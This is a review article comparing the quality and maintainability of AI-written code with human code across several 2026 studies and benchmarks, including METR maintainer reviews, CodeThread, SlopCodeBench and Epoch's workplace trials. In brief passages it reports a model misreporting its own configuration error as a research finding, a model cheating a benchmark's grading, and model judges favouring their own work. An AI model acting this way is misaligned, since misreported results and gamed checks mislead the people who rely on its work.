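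Better models did not consistently write cleaner code either. On LiveCodeBench, the models that solved more problems tended to write longer and more complex programs. When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 29 models on HumanEval, an older set of short exercises, the models that solved more wrote code with fewer warnings. A study that uses only one kind of problem could easily reach either conclusion about models in general.

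### The design of a whole program

All of these programs are short, and most have only one function or a few. Sanfilippo complained about structure, which only programs with several parts have. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) studies a program just large enough to show this structure.

Postgraduate students in a software maintenance course had to program the board game Kalah in Java. Two players move seeds around a board where each has six pits called houses and one called a store. Java programs consist of classes, each of which describes one kind of thing and what it can do. By convention, a good design gives each important thing in the problem its own class and divides the work among the classes.

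The researchers had 93 student programs from 2021, before AI assistants were common, and 57 from 2024. They asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the game 90 times each, with up to five attempts to repair failures. The prompt asked for classes that matched the things in the game, short methods and few dependencies. The researchers compared only programs that passed all 19 tests, and checked which of six concepts (board, game, player, pit, house and store) had their own class.

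| | Students, 2021 | Students, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts with their own class (median of 6) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Programs with a class for houses | 78% | 63% | 19% | 12% | 0% |

The models' programs had fewer classes and less code overall than the students', but a larger share of the code was in one class. The largest class held 31% of the code in a typical 2021 student program and 41–52% in the models' programs. Judged only by the usual count of code smells, most of the models' designs would look better than the students'. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on that count, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse.

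Zhang and colleagues call the models' designs oversimplified. That is a reasonable criticism of a program that other people will extend, but less clearly right for a game of a few hundred lines, which may not need a separate class for houses. Sanfilippo criticised AI code for the opposite fault, needless complexity. Nobody went on to change the games, so the study doesn't show which design would have been easier to work with.

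Without any advice on design, Gemini 3.1 Pro typically put the whole game in one class, and with detailed advice it used four. GPT-5.4 went from four classes to six. A better request can therefore correct part of the weakness, but even with detailed advice the models' programs had fewer concepts than the students' programs.

### Who the human authors were

None of these studies used a sample of average programmers. Each one used people whose code was already available.

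| Study | Human authors | Why they may not be average |
|---|---|---|
| Cotroneo and colleagues; Improta and colleagues | Authors of documented functions in public GitHub projects | They wrote descriptions and published their code, and others may have improved it since |
| Santa Molison and colleagues | People who solved problems on contest and practice sites | They wrote for a quick pass, and nobody had to maintain the result |
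| Zhang and colleagues | Postgraduates in a software maintenance course | They were studying the very quality that the researchers measured |
| Huang and colleagues | None | No comparison with people |

The Python and Java functions came from a collection that ranks projects by popularity, so the people who wrote them are probably better than average. A model whose code is less secure than theirs might still write more secure code than a typical employee. Contest code is probably worse than what the same people write at work, because contestants gain nothing from clear names or a tidy structure. GPT-4o's code can therefore look cleaner than contest code without being as clean as what those people write at work.

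Older studies have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues summarise a comparison by Jamil and colleagues of 984 code samples from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the human-written solutions in the HumanEval benchmark. Neither side was consistently better, though GPT-4 with improved prompts led on several measures. Jamil's team combined the measures using TOPSIS, which ranks candidates by their distance from an ideal one, so the analyst has to decide whether a high or a low value of each metric is ideal. The wrong leap-year function gives reason to doubt the official view that a higher maintainability index is better.

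A University of Otago comparison on 72 Python tasks found that human code followed coding standards better and that GPT-4's code tended to be more complex. The GitHub studies found simpler AI code, but they used very different tasks and prompts. All of these studies used models that are now several generations old.

Kadam cites a study of Java code that comes closest to providing a professional baseline. It compared code from four early models with reference solutions by professionals and found more code smells in every model's code, with a gap that grew as the tasks became more complex. This fits the popular claim that AI-generated code is worse than an expert's better than the other studies here do, but the study didn't compare the models with average programmers, and it used versions of ChatGPT and Codex that are now outdated.

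It is also getting harder to compare models with people who code without AI, because average programmers recruited today probably already write code with a model's help. On many measures, the 2024 students' programs were closer to the models' programs than the 2021 students' programs were. The 2024 students gave fewer concepts their own class, and a typical program kept 40% of its code in its largest class, up from 31% in 2021. The course, the assignment and the lecturers had not changed. Zhang and colleagues don't know which students used AI, but they found that two models from around that time each failed to produce a working game in 90 attempts, so the students must have done much of the work themselves.

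## Data analysis and pull requests graded by specialists

The static-analysis studies took their human code from anyone who had published some, so they don't show how models compare with specialists. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) used the records of specialists who entered a statistics contest in 2016, when no entrant could have had a language model's help.

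### A statistics contest, replayed with a model

The contest was about a common problem, estimating the effect of a program when people choose whether to take part. Suppose a city wants to know how much its job-training course raised the earnings of the people who took it. Those people may have been more ambitious or better educated than the people who stayed away, so comparing the two groups' average earnings would be misleading. A statistician has to adjust for the recorded differences between the groups.

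Each team had to write one script that would do this on 7,700 datasets. The teams never saw the data and worked from written instructions that described how the datasets were laid out and how the organisers would score the results. The organisers took 58 background variables from a real study and simulated the rest, including who received the treatment and what happened to them afterwards, so they knew the true effect in every dataset and could measure each script's error without human graders.

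Nine entries came from teams of PhD-level statisticians. The comparison also included six naive or outdated methods, and the organisers later built nine more entries by combining features of the best ones. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, the most advanced model they could get for this kind of work, and had it write 20 separate scripts.

Their main measure is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For each dataset, they subtracted the true effect from the estimate and divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely the outcome varies. Calling these errors *e*₁ to *e*₇₇₀₀,

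RMSE = √((*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*₇₇₀₀²) / 7700)

Statisticians conventionally call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large, so a script with an RMSE of 3 is useless. The model's 20 scripts fell into four groups.

| Result | Scripts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 3 | Various |
| RMSE between 3 and 219 billion | 5 | Weighting, written from scratch |
| Ran, but with poor estimates | 4 | Weighting, written from scratch |
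| About level with the middle human entries | 8 | Causal forests, from an existing library |

Weighting makes the untreated group resemble the treated group by counting some untreated people more than once. The script estimates each person's probability *p* of receiving the treatment, then gives each untreated person a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone with a probability of 0.5 counts once, someone with 0.99 counts 99 times, and someone with 0.9999999 counts about ten million times. Small mistakes can therefore have very large effects, so careful implementations include safeguards. Perrett and colleagues read the failed scripts and found several conceptual errors, such as reweighting the data incorrectly and giving extra weight to the people whose estimates were least certain.

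The eight good scripts all used grf, a library in which specialists had already solved the difficult part. The model did badly when it tried to write that code itself. It never tried Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that has repeatedly ranked near the top on this kind of problem and that Jennifer Hill, one of the paper's authors, wrote about in 2011. None of its scripts matched the best human entries, although those were ten years old.

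The scripts also had to give a 95% interval for each estimate, a range that should contain the true effect in 95% of datasets. Nearly all the model's scripts gave intervals that contained the true effect less often than that. Many of the statisticians' scripts did too, but their intervals were generally narrower and contained the effect closer to 95% of the time. One of the model's scripts did reach about 95%, but its intervals were tens of billions of standard deviations wide. Two human entries also gave intervals that were too wide, averaging 5 and 6 standard deviations.

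The standard deviation of the RMSE was 0.029 among the human entries and 58 billion among the model's scripts, or 709 without the two worst scripts.

An RMSE does not show how many datasets a script got wrong, because squaring lets one large error dominate. The worst script's RMSE of 219 billion could have come from a single error of 19 trillion standard deviations, with perfect answers on the other 7,699 datasets. The mildest of the five disasters was probably wrong on almost every dataset. With an RMSE of 3.07 and an average error of −2.8, it must have underestimated the effect by a similar amount in most of them. It may be the most dangerous of the five, because anyone would notice an answer in the billions, but a programmer who knows little statistics might believe this one.

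### A better average with worse failures

In this contest the statisticians were better both on average and in their worst cases. But a model can be better than a specialist on average and still have a worse worst case. Suppose each writes ten scripts that estimate a percentage. If the specialist is off by 4 points every time, and the model is off by 1 point nine times and by 28 points once, the model's average error is smaller, at 3.7 points, but its largest error is seven times the specialist's.

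| Measure | Specialist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Worst error | 4 | 28 |
| RMSE | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Share of scripts within 2 points | 0% | 90% |
| Share of scripts within 5 points | 100% | 90% |

The model has the better average, but most people would still hire the specialist to estimate a drug dose. For a rough sales forecast, the model might be the better choice. Most coding benchmarks report only the share of tasks where the program passes, as in the last two rows. The result therefore depends on where the benchmark's designers set the passing threshold, and a wildly wrong answer counts the same as a near miss.

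Perrett and colleagues make a good case that researchers should measure the size of errors. Their evidence about models in general is weaker, because they tested only one model, now several releases old, on one assignment. The comparison also favoured the statisticians in one respect, because each team presumably submitted its best script, while every attempt by the model counted, including three that did not run. An agent that tested its script on a few made-up datasets would have caught the crashes and probably the answers in the billions, but it might not have caught the script that was off by about 3.

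The paper answers the related objection about better prompts by arguing that writing them would take a specialist's knowledge, so the person would deserve part of the credit. That is reasonable for advice such as "use regression trees", but less convincing for an instruction to run the code before submitting it, which any programmer could give.

### Grading models as employees

Statisticians can compute the error in a simulated dataset, but most professional work has no known right answer, so somebody has to judge it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has judged how well AI does the group's own work. In an early attempt, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho gave agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them.

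The group later expanded the exercise. In the October 2026 round, six models received 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They each had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

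In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded AI models' work against a rubric of what they would require from a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye count 65% as a failure because they would have rejected or revised every one of these submissions if it had come from a person.

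A model can score high on a rubric but fully complete a low share of its tasks. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Some items are also much easier than others, so a model that meets 65% of them may have handled much less than 65% of the difficulty.

The work included programming, such as building interactive data tools, and data analysis for research on data centres or trends, but much of the rest was design, writing and planning. The best models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that needed open-ended judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. The code ran properly, but the model misinterpreted the results.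 Skycak made much the same complaint about juniors.

By October, Epoch had dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's general index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models met the lower contractor standard on one task, analysing a data centre. The lead had risen by 17 points in a few weeks, though the two rounds may not be exactly comparable. The graders found that the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

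Epoch's staff wrote the standard for their own specialist work, so they know what matters in it. They are also judging whether a machine could replace them, which might make them strict, although they did hand over the charts. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, depends less on one employer. It contains 240 freelance projects, among them web apps and data analysis but also architecture, animation and audio. As the Center for AI Safety explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with the one that a paid professional delivered. In July 2026 Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 16.1% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The best agent had managed 2.5% when the index began. This all-or-nothing score looks much worse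 than a rubric score, and most of the projects involve little or no code.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Maintainers decide which changes go into a shared codebase, so they are the specialists on it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, asked maintainers to review code that had already passed SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark. The study is the closest thing there is to a blinded comparison of AI and human pull requests.

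The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source projects. An agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it was at the time. Its change passes if it satisfies a set of tests, and the human developer's reference patch passes by definition.

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the problems. Nearly all of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR mixed in 47 of the reference patches and did not tell the reviewers who had written each patch. The reviewers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason.

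The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the same projects had merged years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests failed the maintainers' review. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

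The adjustment makes sense if reviewers sometimes reject good patches and never accept bad ones. If half of a model's patches are good and reviewers accept 68% of those, the model gets 34%, and dividing by 0.68 recovers the true half. But suppose they also accept 10% of the bad patches. A 34% acceptance rate would then mean that a share *q* of the patches is good, where

0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) = 0.34

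This gives a *q* of about 41%, so the adjusted score of 50% would overstate the model's performance. METR's error bars also leave out the uncertainty in the human acceptance rate. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would adjust the same 34% to anywhere from 62% down to 43%. The finding that maintainers reject many working patches still holds, but "roughly half" is a less exact figure than it sounds.

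The reviewers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. If the reviewers were right, the tests had missed these errors, though the reviewers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and most of the further improvement with Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

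METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain.

METR cautions that these results don't show models write worse patches than people under the same conditions. The human reference patches had usually been revised after a colleague's review, while the models had one try and no feedback. On the other hand, the reviewers ignored missing tests, which they would have required from a real contributor. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, so the study concerns small repairs in an unfamiliar codebase. It included no average programmers, and a newcomer's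 first attempt at these problems might have done no better than the models'.

The study is also old for this subject. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured the best models, partly because the problems and their solutions had leaked into training data. Nine months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concluded that the abilities of public models were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newer models would almost certainly pass more of the tests, but it is harder to guess whether maintainers would accept a larger share of the patches that pass. METR found some signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it counted only the models that had been the best of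 their time.

### Scoring taste automatically

Having maintainers review every new model's code is expensive, so a benchmark that depends on them will soon be out of date. Senior SWE-Bench tries to solve this by using models as reviewers. Snorkel, which runs the benchmark, sells data and evaluation services for AI, so it has a commercial interest in people using it.

The benchmark reports two scores. The basic solve rate is the share of tasks where the agent's change passes tests of how the program behaves. For the tasteful solve rate, the change must also do well on a rubric for the code itself, with criteria such as bloat and whether the change follows the codebase's existing practices. The score for each rubric item is the average of grades from two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Snorkel added the second judge in July 2026 to make the results more consistent and reduce the risk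 that a model favours work by its own family. The pair grades about 4% lower than the single judge did.

*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports the July results for 95 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, leaving out 5 on which a top model had found a way to cheat the grading. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 of the 95 tastefully, or 34.7%. All three solved the same 13 tasks, and all failed on another 40. The best open models, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3, solved about 20%.

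Opus 5 passed the behaviour tests on 62.1% of the tasks, or 59, and the judges found its code good enough on little more than half of those. That is close to METR's result, though the models here are much newer and the graders are different. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, passed the tests on about 42 tasks and solved 29 tastefully. Opus 5 therefore gained about 17 tasks on behaviour and only 4 on taste. Karpathy's account predicts this, since taste is much harder than behaviour to check automatically.

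Ehrenberg gives no score for human patches, so 34.7% should not be read as the share of tasks on which a model matches a senior engineer. METR's experience suggests that human patches might not score 100%. If the judges accepted only 68% of them, the models' 34.7% would become 51% on METR's scale.

The score also depends on the judges. Ehrenberg writes that Snorkel tested them extensively against expert human annotators and that the panel agreed with those experts about as well as the single judge had. He does not give the level of agreement, so readers can't tell whether the judges agree with a human expert as often as two human experts agree with each other. Kadam's review, however, found that model judges agree poorly with human readers, and in Epoch's November round models preferred their own work to better work by people. A panel of two models from different companies is a sensible precaution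 against that bias if each favours only its own family, but it would not reduce any preference that all models share for the way models write.

### Disagreement, taste and blinding

Human reviewers have the same kinds of problems, and METR's data allow a rough estimate of their size. The reviewers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, but accepted only 68%. So for around one human patch in six, the reviewer wanted changes to work they considered nearly finished. Some of these requests reflect taste, and some may be because the projects had become stricter in the years since the patches were written.

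The gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter reviewer. Having several maintainers from one project review the same patch independently would help by showing how often they agree. METR instead split the scikit-learn patches between that project's two reviewers, which let it cover more patches for the same money.

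The reviews are still useful even where they reflect taste. Maintainers have good reason to insist on shared conventions, which make a codebase easier to work on even if they are arbitrary. But a reviewer with tastes as strong as Sanfilippo's would also reject some competent human work. Rejection rates therefore mean little unless the same reviewers also grade human code, so METR's 47 human patches may be the most useful part of its design.

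It is also hard to hide who wrote a patch. METR's reviewers knew that some of the patches were by people, and METR concedes that they could have guessed which. A maintainer may remember a patch that the project merged, and AI code often has a recognisable style, which fits Improta and colleagues' finding that it is more predictable than human code. Both kinds of recognition would probably widen the gap, if reviewers are kinder to a patch they remember and harsher on one that looks machine-made. A reviewer who is impressed by AI might instead favour patches that look machine-made. If METR had asked reviewers to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each patch, it could have checked how well the blinding worked and whether the guesses correlated with the verdicts.

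Counting how many agent pull requests real projects merge would avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but a merge isn't always a specialist's decision. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 merged pull requests by agents from May and June 2026, in projects that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. GitHub recorded no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. Half of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex were merged within 11 minutes. The sample is small, and whoever started the agent may have read the code without leaving a review. Still, a high merge rate could mean either that the code was good or that nobody read it.

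## What happens when someone builds on the code later

A project can merge an agent's change without anyone reading it closely, and the change may cause no problems at first. If the code is hard to work with, the problems appear months later, when somebody has to fix a bug in it or add a feature. Maintainability is how easy that later work is. Researchers can try to predict it with static analysis of the code, and METR's reviewers predicted it from experience. A more direct test is to give someone a later task and see whether they succeed.

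A fair test needs two pieces of code that do the same job, one written by a person and one by a model. The later task, and whoever does it, must be the same for both. Real projects almost never contain such a pair, because people rarely write a working feature twice, so researchers have to create one.

### One later task on two versions of the code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a way to produce such pairs in bulk. Their method, CodeThread, takes problems like those in SWE-bench and adds an earlier step to each:

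1. The researchers delete the code inside the functions that the task concerns. They keep each function's first line, which gives its name and inputs.
2. A language model describes what the deleted code did, and an agent writes it again from the description. The human version is simply the original code.
3. The researchers keep the pair only if the agent's version passes every test of the existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the original problem. Both versions then do the same job, as far as the tests can tell, and both still need the later change.
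4. The same agent solves the original problem twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's code. The benchmark's own tests decide whether each attempt succeeds.

One of the descriptions covers a function in astropy, an astronomy library, that joins two tables of numbers side by side. It lists the inputs, the result, the error to raise if the tables don't fit together, and four steps to follow. The agent therefore fills in a design that somebody else chose. On average, this first step involves three or four functions in one or two files. In antirez's terms, CodeThread tests whether code is locally good but doesn't test the big ideas, which he considers the models' weaker side.

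Patel and colleagues took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. The tasks were bug fixes, new features and refactoring (improving the structure of code without changing what it does) in ten programming languages. Four models, all released in 2025 or early 2026, each had one attempt per version. Many pairs were unusable. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, each model had between 186 and 233 usable pairs out of 441 tasks. To compare the models fairly, the researchers used the 406 tasks for which all four had a usable pair.

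The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost when it built on its own code instead of the human code. The last column comes from converting the published percentages back into numbers of tasks and adding them up.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | FeatBench | All 406 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −5.1 | −3.1 | −7.7 | +6.2 | −6.2 |
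| GPT-5 | −1.0 | +3.1 | +0.8 | −12.5 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −13.1 | −6.2 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −6.1 | −3.1 | −6.9 | 0.0 | −6.2 |

The models did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The biggest drop was GLM's 13.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, where changes are longer and spread over several files. The four exceptions are mostly tiny. FeatBench had only 16 shared tasks, so Claude's 6.2-point gain there amounts to one task and GPT-5's 12.5-point loss to two. Every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual also amounts to one task.

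GPT-5 was the exception, solving 187 of the 406 tasks on human code and 187 on its own. Maintainers in METR's study had found GPT-5's patches much weaker on quality than the Claude models' patches, yet Claude did six points worse on its own code than on human code. One reason may be that GPT-5 solved the fewest tasks on human code, so its score had less room to fall. It's also possible that maintainers reject code for reasons that don't hinder a later agent, such as wordiness.

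Across all the attempts, including those outside the shared tasks, the same agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other in 454 cases. The agent succeeded on the human code in about 292 of these (64.3%) and on the agent code in the other 162. Agents vary from run to run, so some of these results would have differed even if the two versions had been identical, but chance alone would very rarely produce a split this uneven. In roughly four out of five attempts, the result was the same whether a human or an agent had written the earlier code.

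### Why complexity scores missed the difference

Patel and colleagues then asked why the human code won in some cases and the agent code in others. They measured the complexity and length of each starting version, using cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume and two similar metrics. None of the differences between the two versions predicted which would win, although an earlier version of the study, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, had reported that complexity and wordiness grew more in agent code.

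A difference in how the agent's code and the human code checked inputs or handled errors was the clearest clue to which would lead to success. When they differed in this way, the odds that only the human code would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. If the odds were otherwise even, that would raise the human code's share of the cases where only one version led to success from 50% to about 65%.

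A small invented example shows how two versions can look equally good to a metric and to a test suite. Both of these functions look up how many seconds a program should wait before giving up:

```
def timeout(settings):
    return settings["timeout"]
```

```
def timeout(settings):
    return settings.get("timeout", 30)
```

The two versions have the same number of lines and the same cyclomatic complexity. If the setting is missing, the first stops with an error and the second returns 30. Both pass tests that always supply the setting. If the next task is to warn users whose settings are incomplete, a programmer building on the first version can catch the error and show a message. The second version raises no error, so the warning won't appear unless the programmer notices that it returns 30 when the setting is missing.

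The real cases are similar. In one C program, the human version of a function reports a failure to the code that called it, while the agent's version checks the error message for certain keywords and, if it finds them, prints the message and carries on. In a TypeScript program, the agent gave a menu option an extra property that disabled it, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The agent that did the later task copied the property to a new option, and all nine later tests failed.

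These differences in behaviour may explain a sizeable part of the gap. A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, labelled the differences, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 48 on whether input checks or error handling had changed. The researchers also had the model trace 262 cases in which only the human code had led to success and the agent's version behaved differently. In 86% of them the difference remained unaltered after the later task, but it led directly to the failed test in only 54 (20.6%). If luck accounts for about as many human wins as there were agent wins, 162, then only about 130 human wins need explaining, and 54 would be a sizeable part of those.

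The design may favour the human code. The project's developers wrote the later tests for the original code, so if an agent's function accepts a call that the original would have rejected, it fails any test that checks for the rejection, even if accepting the call is sensible. In that case, CodeThread measures how well the code fits conventions that the agent could not see, the same problem with unwritten rules that PRAXIS found. The projects are also public, so models have probably seen the original code and its later fixes in training. Finally, the study dropped a pair if the agent happened to restore the function without its original bug, because there was nothing left to fix. This excludes some of the agents' best work, though Patel and colleagues say that most pairs remained.

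Other features of the design favour the agents. They received a finished structure and detailed instructions, and only code that passed every existing test went on to the later task. An agent that has to choose its own structure may leave bigger problems behind. An agent also did the later task, so CodeThread shows what code a 2025 agent can build on, which may not be the code a person finds easy to change.

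### When professionals take over the code

In late 2024, before agents were in wide use, Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran an experiment that had people build on code written earlier (*Echoes of AI*, 2025). They preregistered it, publishing their plan before they collected any data. There were 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and had to extend it without AI. If the AI-assisted code had been harder to work with, the developers who received it should have taken longer or produced worse code.

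The researchers found no significant difference between code first written with AI and code written without it, either in how long it took to extend or in the quality of the result. They measured quality with CodeHealth, a tool that deducts points for more than 25 kinds of code smell. A further analysis suggested that programs by habitual AI users scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, but any advantage from AI was small and very uncertain. In the first phase, developers with an AI assistant had finished sooner, with a median time saving of 30.7%. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, but the completion times don't depend on that tool.

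This experiment is relevant to the comparison with the average programmer because working professionals wrote both kinds of code, for the same assignment at the same time. They were volunteers and unusually senior for such a study, so they were probably somewhat better than average.

Several differences could explain why Borg's result and CodeThread's seem to conflict. In the first phase of Borg's study, developers used AI as an assistant, chose what to keep and could correct it, so their code was partly human. In CodeThread, an agent worked alone. A professional who later finds a function that hides errors may fix it in passing, whereas CodeThread's agents mostly left such problems in place. Borg's single web application also has fewer unwritten conventions than the 78 codebases in CodeThread.

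The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If 53% of people completed a later task on human code and 47% did so on AI code, a gap about as large as Claude's in CodeThread, researchers would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to detect it reliably, many times more than took part. The finding of no significant difference therefore rules out a large penalty for AI-assisted code in this setting, but not one the size of CodeThread's.

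### Changing the same program again and again

Software that people use goes through many changes, and a poor early decision can make every later change harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having agents extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent receives new requirements and the program it has written so far, but has no memory of how it wrote it.

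In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to search Python files for exact text and simple patterns. Then it has to handle JavaScript and C++, then search by the structure of the code, then repair what it finds, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through the first version has to rewrite a lot of it to support the other languages. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the structure itself, which is a kind of decision that CodeThread leaves out.

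Agents never see the tests. The benchmark reports three scores. The strict score counts a checkpoint as passed only if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and for earlier ones. The isolated score ignores the earlier tests. The core score requires only the behaviour that the requirements state or show outright.

It also tracks two signs of untidy code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, where each function counts for its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines. For example, a program might have one function of complexity 12 and 36 lines, which counts for 12 × √36 = 72, and six functions of complexity 3 and 16 lines, which count for 3 × √16 = 12 each. Its erosion is 72/144, or 50%. If the agent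 then adds code for new requirements to the big function until it has a complexity of 20 and 64 lines, that function counts for 160 and erosion rises to 69%.

In the original tests of 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. No model solved any problem from start to finish. Prompts that asked for cleaner code produced better code at the start, but it then got worse at about the same rate. These prompts also raised the cost by 12.1% on average and slightly lowered the share of correct solutions.

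A more recent results table on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, from November 2026, shows limited progress. It does not include the newest models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model (effort setting) | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (extra high) | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
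| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

GPT-5.5 had the best strict score in the original paper, passing 29 of the 196 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra's 16.3% is 32 checkpoints. Models improved much faster on other benchmarks over the same months, but the small gain here doesn't necessarily mean that they can't maintain their own programs. Under strict scoring, one mistake at the second checkpoint makes every later checkpoint fail too if the agent never repairs it. An agent that can't see the tests also has to guess which unusual cases they contain. Judging by the core scores, the best models usually deliver what the requirements plainly ask for.

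These scores have no human equivalent because nobody has had programmers work through the 196 checkpoints under the same rules, and programmers might also fail many of the hidden tests. The paper does compare the code itself with 473 public Python projects, and finds the agents' programs 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. That comparison has problems, because the human projects are established ones that people wanted to keep working on, while the agents wrote programs from scratch with instructions only to solve the problem. The verbosity rules also draw on wasteful habits that people had noticed in agents' code, so agents were likely to trigger more of them.

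It is also unclear whether untidy code causes the failures. Opus 5.5 wrote much less eroded and less verbose code at the extra high setting than at the medium one, but it cost about four times as much and solved slightly fewer checkpoints. Similarly, in CodeThread, the complexity and length of the starting code did not predict which later attempts would fail.

### What happens to merged code in real projects

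Field studies track code that people and agents have added to real public projects, and record when somebody changes or deletes it, and sometimes why. Many report a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' lines change at any moment divided by the rate for human lines. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.5 means agents' lines change at a 50% higher rate.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines that people and agents added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agents' lines changed at about the same rate as human lines. The hazard ratio was 1.11, and the data were compatible with anything from 0.85 to 1.45. But agents' lines received corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reversals) at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones.

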